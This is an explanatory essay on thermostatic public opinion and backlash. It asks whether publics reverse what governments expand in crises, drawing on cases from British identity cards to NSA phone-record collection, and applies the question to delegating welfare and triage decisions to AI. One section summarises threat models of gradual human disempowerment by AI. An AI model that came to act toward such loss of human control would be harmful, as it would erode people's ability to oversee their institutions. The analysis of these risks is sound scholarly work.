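# Thermostatic public opinion and backlash: do they reverse what governments expand in a crisis?

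## What is the claim that the public will reverse crisis measures?

The British government introduced compulsory identity cards in September 1939, within days of the start of the Second World War, and kept them compulsory for more than six years after the war ended. On 21 February 1952 the Minister of Health, Harry Crookshank, told the House of Commons that people no longer had to possess or produce a card (Hansard, 1952). By then several members of Parliament had been urging abolition for years. The police were also routinely demanding the card from almost anyone they dealt with (Egan, 2014, *Harry Willcock*).

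Episodes like this one support a general expectation about democracies, that when a government takes on more power in an emergency, the public accepts it at first, then tires of it, and eventually makes the government give it up. Political scientists' thermostatic model of public opinion points in this direction. A looser body of work covers backlash, meaning widely noticed resistance to a change, or an attempted change, in policy. Some writers on technology now extend the expectation to artificial intelligence. They expect that if governments and hospitals rush to hand decisions to AI systems, people will object and the decisions will return to humans.

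### Crisis expansion and retrenchment

A crisis expansion is a power, programme or technology that a government or institution adopts or enlarges because of an emergency, such as a war, an epidemic or a financial collapse. Examples include food rationing, curfews and software that a health ministry buys in a hurry to trace infections. A pension increase passed in wartime does not count if the government would have passed it anyway.

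Retrenchment is the repeal, lapse or reduction of a crisis expansion. Repeal requires a decision, but a law can lapse without one, for example if it has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Reduction covers the other cases, and the identity card is partly one of them. Crookshank ended the duty to hold a card but kept the registration numbers, because the National Health Service needed a way to tell patients apart and did not want the expense of issuing new ones. Anyone who counts reversals has to decide how to treat such remnants.

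A government may drop a crisis measure because the public has turned against it, but also because the emergency has passed or a new minister wants to save money. Crookshank, for example, told the Commons that ending the cards would save about 1,500 staff and £500,000. A long list of repealed emergency laws would therefore be weak evidence that the public caused the repeals.

### How the thermostat works

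A household thermostat compares the temperature in the room with the temperature set on its dial. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat switches the heating on. As the room warms, the gap shrinks, and the thermostat switches the heating off once the gap closes. Engineers call this negative feedback because the result of the heating, a warmer room, works against further heating.

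Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas, applied the idea to public opinion in a 1995 paper. In his thermostatic model, the dial is the public's preferred level of a policy in absolute terms, written P\*. The room temperature is the policy the government actually supplies. Pollsters seldom measure either. They tend to ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now, and the answers give the relative preference, written R, which in the model is the preferred level minus actual policy. *The Public Is a Thermostat*, a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, says that when government does more, people find it "too hot" and ask for less, and when it does less, they find it "too cold".

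Suppose people want the country to have 100 restaurant inspectors, and the government employs 80. Asked in a survey whether there should be more or fewer, they say "more". After a wave of food poisoning, the government hires another 70, which makes 150, and people now say "fewer". They still want 100 inspectors, but their answer has changed because the government now employs more than that.

Emergencies complicate this because they can change how much government people want as well as how much they get. In the worst week of the outbreak, people may well want 150 inspectors, or 300. They would then call for fewer only after fear had faded and their preferred number had dropped. How far it would drop is uncertain, and a public that has lived through an epidemic might permanently want more inspectors than before.

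In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, Stuart Soroka, a political scientist who has worked with Wlezien since 2001, gave a historical example. Going into 1980, Americans wanted much more defence spending. President Reagan increased it greatly, and demand for more fell over the next several years. By the same reasoning, not every swing in opinion means that people have changed their underlying views. The Monkey Cage post was a reply to the columnist David Brooks, who had taken opposition to President Obama's policies as proof that the public was less liberal than Democrats had supposed. On the thermostatic reading, voters had asked for such policies and wanted no more once they received them.

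### Two reactions that are easy to confuse

"Responsive" has two meanings in discussions of democracy. Public responsiveness means that opinion reacts to policy. When the government spends more, people want a smaller further increase, or a cut. Policy representation means that the government changes policy in response to opinion, for example by making a cut that people want. Soroka told Grossmann that representative democracy needs both. Citizens with no sense of what their government is doing cannot hold it to account, and it is unclear why anyone should act on such poorly informed preferences.

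Public opinion does not control policy directly, as a thermostat controls a boiler. The public can decide that a government has gone much too far, and the government can still keep its measures because ministers disagree, expect the mood to pass, or have more pressing business. A survey in which most people want a tracing app withdrawn is evidence of public responsiveness. Withdrawal of the app would be evidence of policy representation only if the survey, or the discontent behind it, influenced the decision. Much of the confidence that the public will reverse particular measures rests on evidence about opinion alone.

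### The four links

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four links, and all of them must hold:

1. People notice the expansion.
2. They come to want less of it.
3. Officials or courts act on that wish.
4. They act while reversal is still feasible.

A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held. The chance of a reversal would then be about 41%, so a person can find every step likely and still be wrong to expect the outcome.

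People easily notice a measure that affects everyone, such as an identity card or a curfew. Soroka thinks that few people have direct experience of most policies and that they probably learn about them from the mass media. On this view, an expansion has to become news and stay in the news before opinion can react to it. Newspapers can print the figure for a rise in the defence budget, but a change in the software an office uses to sort its files may give them nothing to report. People may also notice the effect of such a change but not its cause, as when applicants find that an agency has become harsher and blame its new director.

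People who notice that government has expanded don't necessarily want less of it. Some emergency measures are popular, and some become part of daily life, which officials can encourage. The historian Jon Agar, in *Identity cards in Britain*, writes that the planners of the wartime register managed public indifference or hostility by building "parasitic vitality" into it. In practice, the identity card depended on its link to things people needed anyway, above all food rations. People who resent a measure may still not want to lose the benefits tied to it.

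Public wishes reach officials through elections, petitions, protests and the fear of them. Judges, by contrast, rule on the law, so the public matters in court mainly because some people are willing to bring or defend a case. Judges can also uphold a measure they dislike. In 1951 the High Court dismissed a motorist's appeal over identity cards, even though the Lord Chief Justice, as Egan relates, sharply criticised the government for keeping wartime laws in use.

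The feedback delay is the time from the start of an expansion to a decision that reverses it. For British identity cards, it was nearly twelve and a half years. The delay did not make the cards harder to abolish, because officials only had to do less than before. They could stop issuing cards at once, and the government saved the cost of 1,500 staff. Other expansions become harder to reverse the longer they last, because more has to be rebuilt. If a government closes its own laboratories in an emergency and buys the service from a contractor, a later government that wants to end the contract must first find buildings, equipment and chemists.

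### AI delegation

AI delegation means handing decisions or tasks that people used to perform to AI systems. Two everyday cases show what that involves.

In a welfare office, for example, a caseworker reads an application for housing support, checks the documents against the rules, phones the applicant if a payslip is missing, and grants or refuses the claim. Under AI delegation, a system reads the file and estimates whether the claim is valid. It may issue the decision itself or recommend one to the caseworker, who signs it. If the office allows her only two minutes for each file, she will accept nearly every recommendation, and the system will in effect make the decisions she signs. A recession that doubles the number of claims in three months gives the office a strong reason to work this way, and applicants who are refused may have no way of knowing that the process has changed.

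Medical triage means deciding which patients to treat first. A nurse in an emergency department looks at a patient, asks questions, takes a pulse and assigns a level of urgency. A delegated version takes in the symptoms and readings and ranks the queue. In an epidemic, with the waiting room full and a third of the nurses ill, few hospital managers would wait long before using it.

How hard it would be to undo either step depends on the human fallback, meaning the staff, skills and procedures that could take a delegated task back. If nurses still triage some of the patients every day, the hospital can switch the software off and suffer little more than a slow week. If it has trained nobody to do the work for ten years, it must first recruit and train people, and someone has to pay for both. The identity card was easier to reverse because ending it released staff, whereas ending an AI delegation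 usually means finding them. The feasibility of reversing an AI delegation therefore depends on how long the feedback takes compared with how quickly the human fallback decays.

### Public reaction as a reason for less worry

Some researchers fear that many steps like those taken by the benefits office and the hospital, each sensible to the people who take it, could together leave humans with little control over the institutions they live under. In the best-known version of this worry, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Once machines can do the work more competitively, decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. Humans could lose control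 this way without any machine seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They think this objection may fail because the pressures in one part of society spill over into the others.

That reply is another form of the thermostatic expectation, and Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences defends a version of it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues alongside one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He observes that both accounts include only positive feedback, in which each harm reinforces the next, and leave out negative feedback, the kind that a thermostat supplies. People appear in them as onlookers, although disruptive technical change has repeatedly produced organised resistance, from the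 machine-breaking of the English Luddites in 1811–1812 to screenwriters' recent strike over the use of AI. He adds a psychological mechanism called reactance, in which people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom are moved to win it back.

This is a strong objection to the prediction of a smooth slide. It is a much weaker reason to expect the public to reverse one, and Jedlička does not present it as such. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts, that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order, and that the timing is hard to predict. He also expects AI to gain defenders, including the workers and firms whose income depends on it. Much of his argument also concerns people who react to AI before it arrives. Preventing a delegation is easier than reversing one several years later, because the human fallback is still intact.

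*The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a more confident forecast. It describes the access and freedom that technology companies had gained in the federal government and predicts a backlash that "could reverse many of these gains". It cites a cycle seen with cars, television and the internet, in which advocates praise the new tool, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond with oversight. But governments regulated all three technologies and removed none of them, so the examples prove less than the word "reverse" suggests. If a benefits office that uses AI has to publish its error rates and hear appeals, it is under better control, perhaps much better, but the AI system still makes the decisions.

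The opposing view is that emergency growth mostly stays, because officials find new uses for what they gained and the public gets used to it. *Britain's fight against ID* (2021), a short history by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, cites the identity card itself as an example, which "like most emergency measures" did not go away when the war ended.

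## How does the thermostatic model work, and what is the evidence?

The thermostatic model starts from a subtraction, which holds in every year:

R = P\* − P

Taking last year's equation away from this year's leaves only the changes, which political scientists mark with the Greek letter delta:

ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

Demand for more of a policy can therefore fall because the government has supplied more of it or because people have come to want less. In the restaurant inspector example, people wanted 100 inspectors and the government employed 80, so R was +20. Hiring another 70 lowered R by 70, to −50.

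Suppose the food poisoning also raises the number people want, from 100 to 180. Even after 70 new appointments, R rises from +20 to +30, so the public wants a bigger increase than before. Then the fear passes and P\* returns to 100. R falls to −50, although the government has neither hired nor dismissed anyone in the meantime. Someone who followed only the polls would see the public support the expansion and later turn against it for no visible reason.

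### What the survey questions measure

Testing the model requires figures for each term. Budgets provide them for P, at least for policies that consist mainly of spending money, but P\* is much harder to measure. Wlezien (1995) wrote in *The Public as Thermostat* that to imagine people with specific preferred levels of spending in mind "would border on the absurd". He treats P\* as the position of the median person in a public where some want more spending than others.

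R is easier to measure. Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an American academic survey, has asked whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on areas such as defence, health and education. "Too little" makes sense only by comparison with what the respondent thinks the government spends today, so the question measures R.

Wlezien condensed the answers into net support, the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". If 40% say too little and 20% too much, net support is +20. The measure is crude. Between a quarter and a half of respondents choose "about the right amount", depending on the policy and the year, and net support ignores how strongly people feel. It is also not measured in dollars, so Wlezien could test whether R falls as policy rises, but not whether it falls one for one, as the subtraction requires.

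He also needed a stand-in for changes in P\*. For defence he used the apparent threat from the Soviet Union, measured as the percentage of Americans who disliked the country minus the percentage who liked it.

### American defence spending, 1977–1991

With data for 15 years, Wlezien estimated this equation:

Change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (change in net dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in net dislike last year) − 2.70 × (percentage change in defence appropriations)

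Appropriations are the sums that Congress votes, here adjusted for inflation. The last term is the thermostatic effect. Each extra 1% that Congress voted was associated with a 2.7-point fall in net support. The standard error is 0.41, so with so few years of data the plausible range is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 points. That range is wide, but all of it is in the direction the model predicts. The full equation accounts for 84% of the variation in the yearly changes.

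The result does not come from President Reagan's first budgets alone. Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, when appropriations rose most, and the coefficient slipped only to −2.46. A Congress that follows public opinion can't explain the result either. If Congress votes more money when the public asks for more, appropriations and public demand should rise together, which would hide a negative relationship rather than create one.

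The reaction was also fast. People responded to the sums Congress voted and showed no separate response to the money the government later spent. Most of the shift already appeared in polls taken in December, soon after the decisions. So when the news covers a policy closely, the time people take to respond need not add much to the feedback delay.

The 11.53 at the front means that if neither the threat nor the budget changes, net support for more defence spending rises by 11.53 points a year. Dividing it by 2.70 gives 4.3, so appropriations had to grow by 4.3% a year in real terms to keep opinion where it was. Wlezien noted that this exceeded the average growth of the economy. He mentioned rising incomes as a possible reason but did not test it.

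Suppose the threat stays the same and Congress raises appropriations by 10%. Net support would change by 11.53 − 27.0, or about −15.5 points. If it started at +20, it would end the year at +4.5, and a second such year would take it to −11, with more people wanting cuts than increases. People who expect the public to rein in an expanding government have this pattern in mind, but it assumes a constant threat, and the threat changes in a crisis.

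### A crisis run through the equation

Imagine a crisis that lasts two years. In year 1 net dislike of the adversary rises by 30 points, as it would if 15% of Americans went from liking the country to disliking it, and Congress raises appropriations by 10%. In year 2 dislike stays high and Congress adds another 10%. In year 3 relations recover, dislike falls by 30 points and Congress holds the budget flat. Nothing further happens in year 4. The equation gives these changes in net support, in points:

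| Year | Constant | Dislike, this year's change | Dislike, last year's change | Appropriations | Change in net support | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.5 | +19.8 | 0 | −27.0 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| 2 | +11.5 | 0 | +18.0 | −27.0 | +2.5 | +6.9 |
| 3 | +11.5 | −19.8 | 0 | 0 | −8.3 | −1.4 |
| 4 | +11.5 | 0 | −18.0 | 0 | −6.5 | −7.9 |

In the first two years the budget grows by 21%, and demand for still more spending rises even though the thermostatic effect is holding it down. Without the first year's 10% increase, net support would have risen by 31 points that year; the increase offset 27 of those points. But a minister reading the polls would see only that the public wanted more. Net support starts to fall in year 3, when the threat recedes, and keeps falling in year 4 because people are still adjusting to the calmer situation.

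Opinion can turn earlier, while the crisis is still under way, if the government keeps expanding. If the adversary remains as unpopular in year 3 as before and Congress raises the budget by 10% for a third time, net support drops by 15.5 points. Fear has to keep growing to sustain support for continued expansion. If Congress holds the budget flat while the threat stays high, opinion does not turn.

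The equation also implies that net support can recover without retrenchment. If the example continues into a fifth year with no change in threat or budget, the constant adds another 11.5 points, and net support ends 3.7 points above its starting level. The amount of spending the public wants has caught up with the amount it has, even though Congress has cut none of the crisis increase. Discontent after a crisis may therefore be temporary, which gives officials who want to keep what they gained a reason to wait.

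These calculations are an illustration based on a small sample. The equation's typical error is 6.8 points, larger than the predicted change in three of the four years in the table, so real polls could easily move the other way in any of those three. The calculations also assume that a fading threat exactly reverses the effect of a growing one. After an epidemic or a terrorist attack, people might stay frightened for longer than this implies, or get used to the new arrangements. The 15 years of data include only one adversary and no war on the scale of those that led to ration books and identity cards.

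### Where the reaction is weaker

Wlezien ran the same kind of test on five kinds of social spending: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He used people's expectations about the economy as the stand-in for changes in P\*. When he matched opinion on each programme with its own appropriations, only welfare showed a reliable reaction, of 0.14 points for each 1% change. The pattern was clearer when he used total social appropriations instead. Each 1% rise in the total went with a fall of 0.18 points in net support across the five programmes. That is one-fifteenth of the reaction to defence, so a 10% increase in all social spending would lower net support by less than two points.

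His explanation is that people hear that a president has cut "social programs" but seldom hear what happened to the budget for one of them, so they react to the general direction. He found no dependable reaction in three other areas (crime, foreign aid and space exploration).

The pattern also appears in Britain and Canada. In the working paper *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2004) compared both countries with the United States, using nearly identical survey questions. In Britain, a rise of £1 billion in defence spending, about 4% at the time, went with a 15-point fall in net support. British opinion also reacted clearly to spending on health and education, and less reliably to spending on roads. In the longer American series, to 2002, opinion moved in the opposite direction to spending in all six areas examined. Canadians reacted reliably to spending on welfare and the environment,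 but not to spending on health, education or transport, and only weakly to defence spending.

We should not treat the size of the American defence effect as a constant. In the longer series, a 3.3% rise in spending went with a fall of 2.1 points, while the appropriations term in the 1995 equation would give a fall of about 9. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later equation uses money spent instead of money voted and lets opinion carry over from one year to the next. But the −2.70 in the crisis example is probably a high estimate of the effect.

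Soroka and Wlezien had expected Canada to come last because several governments act in the same field in a federal country, and citizens have trouble telling what each one is doing. *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy*, a study of Canadian welfare spending, supports this reasoning. It reports that preferences on federal spending moved just as much with provincial spending as with federal spending. Canadians noticed that spending had risen and adjusted what they asked of Ottawa, even if a province was responsible. Three countries are too few to prove that federalism is the cause, since Canada differs from Britain in many other ways. The confusion still matters here because national, regional and local authorities often share the work in an emergency.

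Soroka and Wlezien then separated each programme's budget into the part that rose and fell with social spending generally and the part specific to that programme. Americans responded to the specific part for welfare, but for education and the environment they responded only to the general trend. The British public responded to spending on health and education separately. A crisis expansion can therefore add to a general feeling that government has grown too large without creating demand to end that particular measure. A government might respond by cutting something else.

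### How people find out

Critics of the model have long objected that most people know very little about policy. Soroka and Wlezien (2009) reply in *Degrees of Democracy* that a citizen needs only to sense that policy has gone too far or not far enough, and that only a fair-sized part of the public has to notice. People who pay no attention give answers that do not track policy in either direction, so changes in overall opinion come from people who pay attention.

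The public needs information about spending to respond to it. In their interview with Grossmann, Soroka and Wlezien described how they measured that information for a later book, *Information and Democracy*. They searched relevant stories from 17 American newspapers and transcripts from six television stations, going back to 1980, for sentences about spending going up or down. They found tens of thousands of these sentences a year. For each year, they subtracted the "down" sentences from the "up" sentences to measure what an ordinary reader or viewer would have picked up.

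For defence, welfare and health, news coverage followed the budget, and opinion followed the coverage. For education and the environment, neither link was dependable, even though people say they care about both. Wlezien had expected people to react to each year's news as it arrived, but found that they often reacted to reports that had accumulated over several years. This seems inconsistent with the quick reaction in the December polls on defence. A plausible explanation is that a large and much-reported vote can move opinion in months, while a slow build-up has to be reported repeatedly before people adjust.

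Some of the news coverage was about the following year's budget, so people can react to a change before it takes effect. They also react to the president's party, though Soroka and Wlezien found that news coverage had a separate effect.

All of this evidence concerns budgets, the part of policy that the press can most easily report. An emergency order that lets the police hold suspects for longer does not come with a spending figure for the press to report.

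### Do governments follow?

So far the evidence concerns public responsiveness. Policy representation needs its own equation, and Soroka and Wlezien write it in this form, leaving out the error term:

ΔP this year = constant + b × R last year + c × other influences

The other influences include the party in power and the size of the public debt. If b is positive, spending rises after years in which the public wanted more and falls, or rises less, after years in which it wanted less. The model uses a one-year lag because governments settle most of a year's budget during the year before, so even a fully responsive government would take about a year to act on what the public wanted.

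Soroka and Wlezien report in the opening chapter of *Degrees of Democracy* that government spending in the three countries follows public opinion across many of the 19 policy areas they studied. How closely it does so depends on how much the public cares about the area and how the constitution divides power. Their working paper explains why both matter. The term b × R can be multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the issue matters to people. If that number is close to zero, even a large majority against a measure has almost no effect, because politicians lose little by ignoring it.

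The working paper predicts that presidential systems will follow public opinion more reliably than parliamentary ones. The US Congress can amend the president's proposals year after year, and so correct a policy that has gone too far. In Britain or Canada, the cabinet makes the proposals, and members of its own party can usually stop it only by voting down its bill or, at the extreme, by bringing down the government and facing an election. This gives a cabinet more room than a president to keep its emergency powers.

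A positive b does not prove that politicians followed the public, because, as Soroka and Wlezien point out, both may be responding to something else. This is a serious problem after a crisis, when the end of the emergency can influence both at once.

Policymakers also respond only partially to public preferences. American preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal direction through the 1980s. Wlezien observed that these long swings would not have occurred if policymakers had simply followed the public, because the gap between wanted and actual spending would have closed quickly. In the best-documented case, then, the public could keep asking for a correction for years.

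Budgets are also a favourable case for the thermostatic model. Wlezien chose them partly because government makes spending decisions clearly and at regular intervals. Congress has to vote the money again every year, so legislators reconsider spending even if nobody campaigns on it, and they can satisfy a mildly discontented public with a 3% cut. Most emergency laws don't come up for regular renewal and are hard to cut back slightly. Unless a law has a sunset clause, legislators have to find time to repeal it, and a measure such as a compulsory identity card is difficult to reduce by a small amount. Mild discontent that is enough to trim a budget may therefore never lead legislators to abolish an emergency measure.

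### Immigration in 13 European countries

Immigration is a useful test because it is largely a matter of rules and few subjects have had more attention from European voters. Van Hauwaert (2023), in *Immigration as a thermostat?*, tested both halves of the model in 13 West European democracies between 1980 and 2017. He combined 518 series of survey questions into a yearly measure of how restrictive public opinion was in each country. He measured policy by the number of asylum seekers arriving per 1,000 inhabitants, reasoning that governments still had some freedom over how many to admit.

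Governments appeared to respond to public opinion. Fewer asylum seekers arrived after opinion became more restrictive, and the relationship was statistically significant. Opinion also became more restrictive as asylum numbers rose, in line with the thermostatic model, but this effect was very small and was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. Ten more asylum seekers per 1,000 inhabitants would have shifted opinion by about one per cent, and the average country received 1.2 per 1,000.

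Van Hauwaert concludes that an immigration thermostat exists but is lopsided, with policy more responsive than the public. The figures support the claim that it is lopsided better than the claim that it exists. The estimated effect of asylum policy on public opinion is so small and uncertain that one would also expect it if people were not reacting to the policy at all.

The measures may partly explain this result. Asylum numbers depend on wars abroad as well as rules at home, and they tend to fall after a sudden peak whatever the government does, although Van Hauwaert accounted for the crisis years of the 2010s and tried other policy indexes. His measure of opinion also includes questions, such as how people feel about marriage with foreigners, that don't measure whether they want the country to admit more or fewer people than it does now. The answers are closer to P\* than to R, and the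 model does not predict that P\* will fall when policy expands.

Another result may explain the lopsidedness. In the fuller versions of the analysis, opinion reacted significantly to the overall rate of immigration, including the many arrivals that European governments could not control because of free movement within the single market. People seem to have responded much more to how many foreigners were coming than to what their own government had decided about asylum. Governments then changed the policies they could control. For crisis measures, this suggests that opinion may move with visible trouble, such as the queues, the arrivals or the death toll, and that a measure whose effects few people see could provoke no reaction at all.

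## Where does the thermostat fail?

Few European voters could have followed their governments' asylum decisions in detail, and the same is true of most policies. Voters need some source of information to know even roughly where policy is going.

### When the parties agree

In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues address this difficulty by arguing that people seldom track policy and instead infer it from a party cue, meaning a party's known stand on an issue. Most Americans know which party holds the White House, and they know roughly that Democrats want government to do more and Republicans want it to do less. They can therefore guess where policy is going, and because they are usually right, opinion moves much as it would if they had studied the budget.

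President Obama's health reform is one of their examples. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one that Republican Mitt Romney had put forward in Massachusetts. Americans still saw the reform as decidedly liberal because a Democratic president proposed it and nearly all the votes for it came from Democrats.

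A change of government can change poll results substantially without changing anyone's mind. Coggins and colleagues imagine a scale of how much government people want, from 0 (far left, the most) to 100 (far right, the least). Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters are at or below 30, a third are between the parties, and a third are at or above 70. All of them must tell a pollster either that "government should do more" or that "government should do less".

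Under the Democrats, only the left-hand third (33.3%) say "more". When the Republicans take over and move policy to 70, it is to the right of the middle third, so they say "more" too and the share rises to 66.7%. It falls back to 33.3% when the Democrats return. Real swings are smaller and smoother because some people answer "about right" and a new government needs years to move policy.

In another version of the example, both parties stand at 50 and move to 30 together in an emergency. If the middle third are spread evenly between 30 and 70, the share who want more government should fall from 50% to 33.3%, provided that people notice the move. People who judge policy only by the president's party won't notice it, because the same party is still in office and the other one would have done the same. If the party-cue theory is right, an emergency measure of any size could avoid a public reaction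 if both parties supported it.

To test the theory, Coggins and colleagues sorted 364 survey questions, which pollsters had asked 7,693 times in all, by policy topic. This gave them 66 series of opinion over time. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, the book version of the research, name the three kinds of issue that the theory distinguishes:

- On partisan issues, such as taxes and business regulation, the parties regularly take opposite sides, so opinion should swing against the president's party.
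- On nonpartisan issues, such as space travel and public lands, the parties mostly do the same things or differ only for short periods, so a change of president should make no difference.
- On cultural-shift issues, people change their underlying views, so opinion should keep moving in one direction. The examples are equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people.

For 34 of the series, Coggins and colleagues calculated whether opinion had, on average, moved towards the president's party or away from it.

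| Kind of issue | Series tested | Moved away from the president's party | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 21 | 20 | About half |
| Nonpartisan | 10 | 4 | None |
| Cultural shift | 3 | 1 | None |

Opinion on the general scope of government moved away from the president's party by 0.775 points a year, or about 6 points over an eight-year presidency. Trade unions were the only partisan issue on which opinion did not move as expected. The parties fought over unions in the 1940s and 1950s and then mostly left them alone. The nonpartisan group includes crime and Social Security, the public pension system, which matter a great deal to voters. Soroka and Wlezien had argued that people react on issues they care about, but these two cases suggest that caring about an issue is not enough to produce a reaction.

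Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues by their own judgement, and they describe the results as illustrations more than formal tests. I would add no weight to the neatness of the table for another reason: 

the test measures reaction to the president's party, and Democratic presidents usually do expand social programmes. A public that followed actual policy closely would produce much the same swings.

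Soroka and Wlezien maintain that people respond to policy itself as well as to the party in power. Soroka told Grossmann that reacting to the president's party is not irrational, because it is a meaningful but imperfect cue. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) estimates both influences together, using American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Each extra $100 billion of total social spending, in 2012 prices, was associated with a 2.4-point fall in net support. The fall was still 2.1 points after accounting for the president's party, and net support was a further 3.1 points lower under a Democratic president.

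If people followed only the party cue, the effect of spending should have largely disappeared. Party cues therefore don't seem to explain the whole reaction, but they do add to it. Earlier research had found no such effect, which Van Hauwaert and colleagues take as a sign that party cues have gained influence. An emergency measure that both parties support would not provoke this part of the reaction, so it matters whether AI becomes a party issue.

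### When people change their minds for good

The thermostat brings opinion back only if the public's preferred level of policy stays roughly the same. On the three equality issues, that level changed. Coggins and colleagues found that support for equal rights rose by between 3.5 and 6.8 points a decade, depending on the group, and did not reverse when control of the White House changed.

The change happened because younger generations started out with different views and because people of all ages changed their minds. In a long-running American election survey, 21% of respondents born in the 1890s or earlier chose the strongest statement in favour of an equal role for women, compared with 70% of those born in 1991 or later. Within each generation, support rose by about 0.6 points a year.

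Atkinson and colleagues list war, economic depression and social movements as events that can change views permanently. If a crisis has this effect, people may come to see the emergency level of government activity as normal.

There is little evidence that crises change opinion lastingly, because the lasting changes that Coggins and colleagues measured all concern equality. Taken together, their series on partisan issues show no significant trend between 1953 and 2011, which includes the Vietnam War and the attacks of September 2001. They accept that historical events can move opinion on these issues but say that the effects do not last. But some lasting change may not show up in their series. When people are asked whether they want "more" or "less" of a policy, their answers will show no trend if the policy has grown as fast as the amount they want.

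Economic growth can raise the public's preferred level of spending more slowly, as Wlezien suspected in the case of defence. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found evidence of this in social policy, where net support rose as the economy grew when they held spending constant. A programme that seemed excessive when a government introduced it may look ordinary after 20 years of growth, even if nobody decided that the emergency level was right.

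### When people cannot see the policy

The news gives people plenty of information to react to on defence spending. In *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019) found about 99,000 articles in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1980 and 2015 with a sentence indicating whether defence spending was rising or falling.

Newspapers have nothing of this kind to print about a secret programme. In October 2001, after the September attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records listed the numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what people said. The agency relied at first on the president's authority, and from 2006 it relied on orders from a court that sat in secret.

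USA Today reported the collection in May 2006. Polls taken soon afterwards conflicted. Most respondents to a Washington Post-ABC News poll found the collection acceptable, while more respondents to a Gallup poll disapproved than approved. The government did not confirm the report, and the collection continued.

In June 2013 the Guardian published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The government then had to admit to the programme and defend it. In Pew Research Center polls, more Americans approved of the government's data collection than disapproved in July 2013, but by January 2014 more disapproved. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection by the NSA. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government could still obtain particular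 ones with a court order.

The feedback delay was 13 years and 8 months, and the programme had been officially secret for all but the last two years. Once people had reliable information, opinion turned within months and Congress acted fairly quickly. But public opinion was only part of the reason. A federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress had to vote because the provision the government relied on was about to expire. Without that deadline, the new majority against the programme might have waited much longer.

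The case also counts against a strict version of the party-cue theory. The collection ran under a Republican president and then a Democratic one, so people could infer little about it from the president's party, yet opinion still moved after the leak.

### When the reaction has another target

People often react to social spending as a whole and not to one programme, as Wlezien's early results suggested. Van Hauwaert and colleagues returned to the question of why American opinion on different social programmes tends to move together. A single common factor accounts for slightly more than half of the variation in opinion across education, the environment, health and welfare. They considered four explanations:

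- Economic growth changes how much people want of all the programmes at once.
- People react to each programme's own budget, and the budgets rise and fall together.
- People react to total social spending.
- People react to the president's party.

They found support for all of these except separate reactions to each budget, though they saw hints of one for welfare. Nearly half of the variation is still specific to individual areas, so opinion can turn against one programme. But a fall in support for "more spending" after an emergency is poor evidence that this has happened.

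National averages can also hide differences between groups. Soroka and Wlezien told Grossmann that Americans of different incomes, levels of education and party loyalties adjust their preferences in much the same way. Income seems to matter more in Western Europe. *Going beyond inequality* (Romero-Vidal and Van Hauwaert, 2025) studied support for redistribution in seven European democracies between 1980 and 2017. Poorer people wanted more redistribution as inequality rose, while middle- and higher-income groups reacted more to the government's ideology. *The Public as Thermostat 2.0*, by Van Hauwaert and Romero-Vidal, also reports that opinion and redistribution policy respond to each other unequally across lower- and higher-income groups.

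These findings concern redistribution and may not apply to emergency powers. If they do, a measure that falls mainly on poor people, such as stricter checks on benefit claims, could anger those it affects without changing average national opinion much. Hard times don't necessarily make people more sympathetic either. Romero-Vidal and Van Hauwaert found that support for redistribution declined in every income group during economic downturns.

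### When the result depends on the measurement

Governments often suspend rights in an emergency. If support for democracy also worked like a thermostat, people would rally to democracy whenever a government weakened it. Claassen (2023), *In the Mood for Democracy?*, corrected a 2020 article of the same title that had reported this pattern. The article measured public support for democracy by combining survey answers from 135 countries over up to 30 years. Support fell soon after a country became more democratic and rose after it became less so. People seemed to react against stronger checks on the government and protection of individual rights, but not against freer elections.

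The reported effect was small. In the corrected version, a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy immediately lowers support by about 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread).

Hu, Tai and Solt (2022), in *On Data 'Janitor Work' in Political Science*, found errors in Claassen's data and claimed that his result vanished once they fixed them. Claassen acknowledged that he had used the wrong sample size for a Canadian survey and had sorted the answers to one question differently in two rounds of an Asian survey. After he corrected both errors, the estimate changed only from −0.058 to −0.061, and he kept his conclusion.

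The same critics, Tai, Hu and Solt (2024), also objected more broadly in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* that Claassen had treated his estimates of public support as exact, although each was uncertain. In a correction to their article, they accepted that the thermostatic effect appears if one ignores this uncertainty, but reported that it does not hold once one accounts for it, even with additional data.

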